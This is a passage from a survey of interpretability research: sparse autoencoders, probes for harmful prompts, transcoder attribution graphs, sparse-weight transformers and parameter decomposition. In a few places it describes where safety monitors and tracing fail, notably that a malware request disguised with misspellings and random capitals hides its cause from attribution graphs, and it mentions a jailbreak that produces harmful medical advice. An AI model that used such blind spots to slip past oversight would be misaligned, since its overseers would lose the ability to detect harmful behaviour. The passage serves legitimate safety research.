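Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions, using all the latents, scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 below it on new ones. The lost information was useful mainly on new prompts, where a safety monitor's accuracy matters most.

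Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and telling whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

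The researchers tested whether adding the latents as a sixth method would help a practitioner who already had the other five. They chose the best method on validation data, with and without the latents as an option, and compared the results on test data. With plenty of examples, they chose the latents on 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average test performance. The latents gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with very uneven classes. When the researchers corrupted some training labels, the latents did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

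Latents also often did worse when the test data changed. A latent for "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A reader couldn't have predicted this gap from the label, which was accurate for English. Templeton and colleagues had found this weakness hard to measure.

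An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how much such a result depends on the baseline. Latents from the last token alone beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the standard methods still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that could also use the whole prompt, the figure fell to 8.7%.

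### What the probes do not test

The main argument for sparse autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples or a concept chosen in advance. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in response to the DeepMind results that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better. The experiments tested whether classifiers should depend on only a few concepts, not whether latents describe the model well.

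The logic of this argument seems right. Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information that isn't available to a probe on the activations, and training also fits the probe's direction to the labels. But a member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against autoencoders, because harmful intent is the sort of concept a safety tool ought to find. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. In that case, predicting whether the model refuses would be a fairer test.

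Latents did help researchers find flaws in their datasets in these studies. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the probes that outperformed the latents had also benefited from them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed not to match the labels in a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models judged, by majority vote, that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the latent did considerably better than a probe trained on the original labels.

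Even this advantage is smaller than it looks. Kantamneni and colleagues later found similar problems by running an ordinary probe over a lot of text and reading the passages where it scored highest. Autoencoders weren't necessary in these cases, though they are more convenient because public dictionaries come with labels.

Marks puts more weight on using sparse autoencoders to correct a model when no available data isolates the fault. In earlier work, he and others removed a gender bias from a classifier of short biographies without labelled examples of gender. They picked out the latents that concerned gender and switched them off. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. The argument still holds for faults that particular words don't reveal, but it needs a demonstration on a harder task.

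### When curves use up the dictionary

The models behind these criticisms mostly treat a feature as a single direction, but some features are curves, like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how such a feature could distort scaling. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, and adding more doesn't help. But if the feature is a circle, the autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, each with its own latent.

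A new latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most, and that could be another arc of a common curve instead of a rare feature the dictionary still lacks. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a curved feature with *n* latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If every feature is curved in this way and β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of *N* latents discovers grows as

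$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature can reduce the number found even more. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all went to the curved one.

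Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model's true features. Encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues found that extra latents soon stopped helping when points in their toy data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, and the autoencoder didn't keep dividing the curve. If real features vary in strength in the same way, curves may use up few latents.

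### Repairs and replacements

By early 2025, there were at least eight autoencoder designs, and most improved the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues tested all eight as classifiers and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Matryoshka autoencoders are a more promising fix because they target a specific fault. Chat data also made a measurable difference to the detection of harmful requests.

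Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. For a concept that someone can name and label, a linear probe usually takes less compute and is more accurate. For exploring a model without labels, individual neurons are now a competitive alternative to autoencoders. A neuron can have a describable function even if no latent matches it, and the agents and tools of 2026 make such functions much easier to find than in 2024, when the case against neurons seemed strong. That year, Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the latents they sampled had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3, and that latents were much easier to interpret than neurons.

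Researchers still use dictionaries to generate hypotheses. Lasy and colleagues, for example, used them in 2026 to describe what a router sends to each expert. But a dictionary for the residual stream shows only what is present at one layer, not how the model computed it. To follow a computation across layers, many researchers replaced autoencoders with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstructing the input.

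## How much of a single computation can be traced?

Suppose one autoencoder finds a latent for Dallas in the residual stream before an MLP, and another finds a latent for Texas after it. The MLP seems to have computed which state Dallas is in, but the two latents don't show how. Each latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that circuits built from such latents tend to become intractably large.

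A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but its training target is the MLP's output instead of its own input *x*:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder's latents take the place of the neurons. A latent with activation *a* and decoder direction *d* writes *a* *d* to the residual stream. If a latent in a later layer has encoder direction *e*, this adds *a*(*d*·*e*) to its input, ignoring normalisation. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 1.5, the first latent adds 3. The dot product is the same on every prompt, so a researcher can read the connection directly from the transcoders' weights.

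It isn't clear whether using transcoders instead of autoencoders reduces accuracy. According to Shi and colleagues, transcoders matched or beat autoencoders in one comparison on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, but were strictly worse in Google's tests on six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to trace how a model chooses a single token. The paper develops the method on an 18-layer research model and also applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

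They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanation, because models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. It also left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthened each other. If the model itself has that loop, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

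The next step is to replace all of the model's MLPs with the transcoder. With ten million latents, the resulting model had the same most likely next token as the research model on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the research model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million latents.

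A replacement that matches the original only half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a separate version for each prompt. They calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. On that prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. This doesn't show that the explanation is right, because the outputs would also match if the transcoder always predicted zero and the error nodes supplied each MLP's entire output.

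With attention and normalisation frozen, the only remaining non-linearity is the threshold each latent applies to its own input. The effect of one latent on another is then the first latent's activation times a fixed weight, which sums the contributions of every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These products are the edge weights of the attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens.

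The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They turn each node's incoming edges into shares that sum to one, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path to the output. If "say Austin" gets half its input from "Texas", and "Texas" gets 60% of its input from "Dallas", then "Dallas" has a 30% influence on "say Austin" by this path. Keeping only the nodes with the most total influence removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

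The last two steps need human judgement. A researcher labels the latents and groups those with similar roles on this prompt into what the paper calls supernodes. The researcher then changes the groups' activations in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have found the state and then the state's capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph to find out which.

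The graph contains groups of latents for "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" group activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". Both "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" group. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

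Suppose "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 0.5 from error nodes, for a total of 6. If "Texas" depends entirely on "Dallas", removing "Dallas" takes away 3.5. The 2 from "say a capital" remains, so we should expect the model to name a capital, but perhaps the wrong one.

The real model behaved this way when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the groups. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the "Texas" latents less active but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

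A fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" is weak evidence for the graph. With attention frozen, a direct effect of one latent on another is almost certain to appear, because the intervention uses the same weights as the graph. The change in the final answer is much better evidence. The researchers also had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero often had too little effect.

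A more convincing experiment used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the latents for California. When the researchers inhibited the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a memorised association between Dallas and Austin can't be the whole explanation. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

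### How often does this work?

The Dallas example was a success, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They caution that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that each graph takes a few hours of human effort, for prompts of only tens of words.

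Some of the successful traces revealed things that couldn't have been inferred from the model's answers alone. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Haiku activated latents for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word, and the graph can't show which.

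Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path can't be traced back past one. Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. When the research model completed a prompt about patent examiners, the share was 61% with cross-layer transcoders and 37% with ordinary transcoders. On a malware request disguised with misspellings and random capitals, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. The graph showed latents for refusal but not what had activated them. This is a serious gap for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the important ones.

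A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output accurately while computing it differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are more reliable for a latent's effects a few layers later than for its effects many layers later.

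Researchers can also mislabel latents. To add two numbers, Haiku uses one path to work out the last digit and others to estimate the size of the sum, then combines the results into the answer. When the researchers labelled latents from ordinary text alone, they mistook one that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Addition is easier to check than most behaviour because researchers can test a latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect labelling mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as shades of refusal.

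*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open library for building the graphs, so other groups can now examine these results. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Tracing with the model's own neurons

Graphs made of neurons need no transcoder, so they have no error nodes for what a transcoder fails to reconstruct. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. But the researchers set every neuron below a threshold to zero, which damages the model before tracing starts. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had tested tracing through all the neurons.

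The method differs from earlier attempts in two ways. It uses the neurons' activations, where many studies had used the entries of the MLP's output vector. That vector's space has no special axes, and switching to activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. The method also uses a better attribution technique, RelP, which treats each non-linearity as multiplication by a constant for the given prompt and splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors.

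A neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 1 has an activation of 1.76. RelP treats SiLU as multiplication by 0.88, the factor SiLU applies at 2. Without a correction, the gate and up values would each get credit for the full 1.76, for a total of 3.52. RelP halves the credit, so each gets 0.88 and the total matches the activation. RelP needs one backward pass, while the older approach used ten in these experiments.

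Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores when the other neurons were set to their average values. These neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from autoencoder latents.

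A list of 200 neurons is short, but a list of the connections between neurons can be much longer. In a separate test that began with the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers only got a faithfulness score above 0.8 by keeping about 100,000 connections, far too many for a person to read.

They also repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They traced 257 important neurons and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match those Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the expected way. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

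Two different models, studied with different units, gave encouragingly similar explanations. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons, and the other 234 also influenced the answer. The labels were also imprecise; one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

The choice of unit involves a trade-off between training cost, the length of the explanation and how much it leaves out.

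| Unit | Extra training | Main drawbacks for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None | Hundreds of units even for simple behaviours, some with several meanings |
| Autoencoder latents | One dictionary per layer | Reconstruction errors, and no direct account of what the MLP computes |
| Ordinary transcoders | One per layer | Reconstruction errors, and long chains of near-duplicates |
| Cross-layer transcoders | About 210 GPU-hours for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,800 for one with 9 billion | Reconstruction errors, and shortcuts that the model may not use |

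The training compute figures are Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for Google's Gemma 2 models. The choice between neurons and transcoders may also matter less than it seems, because Shabalin and Piotrowski report that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". For a new model, starting with neurons takes less compute. Transcoders are worth training when the aim is a short explanation and someone is prepared to check it against the original model.

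### When attention does the work

Both kinds of graph treat attention weights as fixed. This matters little in the Dallas example, but for some prompts it removes the whole explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

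In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into separate terms, one for every pairing of a latent at the current token with a latent at the earlier one, plus some for biases and reconstruction errors. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to the earlier token. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge, to find which heads to examine.

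Kamath and colleagues found two stages in the Aunt Sally example. First, some heads carry "Aunt" to the next word, where a latent represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle latent from what those heads could match, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of Sally. They had to remove it in 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many.

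The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits, and others attend to it if the colour clashes. The model doesn't appear to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

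These cases suggest that a few kinds of pairing can explain a useful part of an attention score, though Kamath and colleagues call their picture a dramatic oversimplification. The method lists what raises or lowers each score, but it doesn't automatically show which competing tokens mattered in the softmax. It also uses autoencoders on the residual stream, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that a "correct answer" latent on 1945 directed attention to option B. They couldn't work out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured that part of the computation.

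Others have tried replacing attention itself with sparse units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this for a two-layer model, using transcoders for its MLPs, and recovered the kind of copying circuit that completes "Aunt Sally", but the model was too weak to show much else. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for the signals between attention heads in the original model's weights and activations, without using substitutes.

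### One prompt and one token at a time

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, and it is hard to combine many graphs into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The graphs for two of these prompts may therefore share few latents, even if the model does much the same thing on both.

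The transcoder's weights don't depend on the prompt, but they are hard to use as a general map because they seem to include accidental connections created by superposition. Many of the largest weights link latents that are never active together. The researchers filtered out these accidental connections by emphasizing pairs of latents that are often active at the same time. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it can also discard real ones, such as when one latent always suppresses another and the two are therefore never active together.

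Graphs for single prompts can also miss part of the computation, because they normally include only active latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. When the model correctly says which sport Michael Jordan plays, its answer depends on these latents being off, but the graph omits them because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which requires some idea of what to look for.

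The work grows with the length of the output. At three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 2,000-token chain of reasoning would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Many tokens are routine and could be skipped, but someone has to decide which ones. Separate graphs also don't show how a decision developed over the whole answer.

Automation could remove much of this labour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes each neuron in a circuit with two lists. The first records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. The system groups neurons with similar lists. One language model then writes labels for each group, and another tries to predict the lists from the labels.

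On the state-capitals task, predictions based on machine-written labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input lists, about the same as for human labels (0.78). For the output lists, the correlation was 0.81 with machine-written labels and 0.65 with human labels. The machine-written labels had an advantage because the system wrote several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. In Llama 3.1 8B, the system also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that produces harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the model by changing them.

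A person still has to choose the number of groups. Any mistakes in the attributions also carry over to the labels. The attributions again treat attention as fixed, so a label can predict both lists perfectly and still not explain why the model attended to the words it did.

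## Can the weights be made sparse or split into readable parts?

An attribution graph covers one token on one prompt, but a model uses the same weights on every prompt. If researchers could explain the weights, the explanation would also apply to prompts that nobody had traced. In an ordinary model, almost every weight is non-zero and few have a recognisable function, so reading them directly doesn't explain how the model works. Researchers have instead tried training new models with so few connections that a person can follow them, and rewriting an existing model's weights as a sum of simpler parts.

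### Training with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. This is far more drastic than the clusterability loss, which moves connections into chosen groups. A mixture-of-experts model isn't sparse in this sense, because almost all the weights inside its experts are non-zero.

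With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers also added a dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the model wouldn't need to use its connections to memorise common pairs of tokens.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their pruning procedure learns an on/off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Nodes that are switched off are fixed at their average activation over the training data. The procedure removes as many nodes as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

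This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, Gao and colleagues fixed only the circuit's nodes at their average values, and performance collapsed. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign, which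 favours a closing mark of the same kind.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter on other text. Gao and colleagues found that some of these neurons and channels, but not all, keep a single meaning across the whole training set.

A second circuit, for closing nested lists, gave more convincing evidence because it predicted the model's mistakes. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model treats the list as nested. Among 40 tokens they average 0.05, so the model would be expected to mistake the nested list for a flat one.

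The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment also made the sparse model close a flat list twice. Few explanations in this field have predicted errors that nobody had noticed. But the researchers needed about a day of work for each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple.

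### The price of sparse weights

For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, since training has more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

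Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. Sparse models can't make good use of the fast units because their non-zero weights are scattered. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap, because they would need extra space for wiring.

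They therefore also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", pairs of maps that translate activations between the two models before each block. Training included hybrid runs that switched from one model to the other partway through, and it penalized these runs when their predictions differed from the dense model's.

Researchers tested the bridges, which translate changes in the sparse model into changes in a four-layer dense model, by giving the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that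 the two models represent some of the same variables, but they don't show that both models compute them in the same way.

### Are the pruned circuits the model's own?

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication that used sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but their advantage on the third was less consistent. The replication also gave reasons to doubt that the circuits match what the full models do.

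One check used a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Nothing in the stories would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a real skill, choosing correctly between "he" and "she", was smaller, at about ten nodes. But because pruning can find circuits for skills the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds need a stricter test than low loss.

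Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Every example used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on choosing the opposite gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, as one would expect if they chose the opposite gender to the second name.

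Pruning also changed how individual parts behaved. In the full model, one head attended back to the person's name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token. Some nodes represented different things before and after pruning.

These results are evidence against the pruning method but not against sparse training, and they don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. The replication set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had noted that circuits did much worse when removed nodes took random values from the training data instead of their averages. Their bracket circuit is better supported, because they checked its predictions on the full model.

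In a reply, one of the developers of parameter decomposition reported similar problems in their own work and suspected cancellation was the cause. Suppose two nodes outside a circuit add 2 and −2 to the same logit. Removing either one changes the prediction, but removing both does not, so pruning can discard two nodes that both matter. With thousands of nodes to choose from, an optimiser can find many such combinations. The developer suggested removing random subsets of the supposedly unimportant nodes, or the subsets that do the most damage.

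### When does a single weight matter?

Changing one weight and leaving the rest of the model intact avoids the misleading results that pruning can produce. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ran such a test in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, without choosing a task in advance. They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model over a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each expressing a possible rule for when the weight matters.

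To score a rule *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where the rule holds, then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

They also computed the recovery with the weight present only where the rule does *not* hold, and called this the inverse. The score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Keeping it only where the rule holds cuts the rise to 0.0002, so the recovery is 0.8. Keeping it only elsewhere leaves a rise of 0.0009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that holds on more than half of all tokens fails automatically, because a rule that always holds would otherwise get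 a perfect score.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from OpenAI | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these percentages are shares of the non-zero weights. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The last column is a better guide. For Pythia, nearly all the apparent successes depended on which text the researchers happened to draw. (The later paper's own abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the columns.)

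Some of the rules are simple. One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". One neuron responds to numbers and has nine input weights, with separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have a reliable rule.

That still leaves 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add the zero weights to their count and conclude that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true, but it mostly reflects how many connections are missing, rather than how well anyone understands those that remain. The true share of explainable weights could be higher than 15%, because the rules only look at nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this refers to a person". But a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the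 weight does in those cases. Like other tests that ablate one component at a time, this one can also miss a weight if other weights do the same job.

### Splitting the weights of an existing model

A dense model's individual weights may be the wrong units for interpretation. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for better ones without changing the model. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method aims to find components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

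The first aim alone settles very little, as a small matrix shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first split needs only one component for each input, because the other gives zero. If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the second split is better. Which components are useful therefore depends partly on the data.

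Each component in the first version was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components for an eight-billion-weight model would contain eight trillion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $u_c v_c^\top$, like the four in the example. Each subcomponent measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a subcomponent takes 8,192 numbers to store instead of 16.8 million.

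A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, write the main losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}}=\frac1N\sum_{l}\Big\lVert W^l-\sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}}=\sum_{l,c}|g_c^l(x)|^p,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x\mid W'_s),\,f(x\mid W)\big).$$

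Here *l* runs over the weight matrices, *N* is the number of weights, and $f(x\mid W)$ is the model's output. The first loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and the second makes few of them important. For the third, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance $g_c$ and 1, compares the resulting output with the original model's, and repeats this *S* times. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore never changed, while one with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1.

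The random strengths guard against marking subcomponents as unimportant just because their effects cancel. If two subcomponents add 2 and −2 to a logit, turning both off leaves the logit unchanged. But at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 they add 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which raises the loss, so training has to mark both as important.

Christensen and Smith tested the method on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. A special marker appeared twice in each sequence, and the model had to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. The decomposition showed the two expected steps. First, the token after the first marker attends to that marker. Then the final marker attends to that token. Five of the six matrices they decomposed needed only one subcomponent, and the other needed 11.

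The decomposed model gave almost exactly the same outputs as the original, but its attention pattern matched less well in the first layer, where the KL divergence from the original's was 0.385, than in the second, where it was 0.002.

### A whole language model in 10,000 parts

The largest language model that researchers had fully decomposed by late 2026 is small, with four layers and 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, VPD, uses random strengths and also searches for the strengths that do the most damage.

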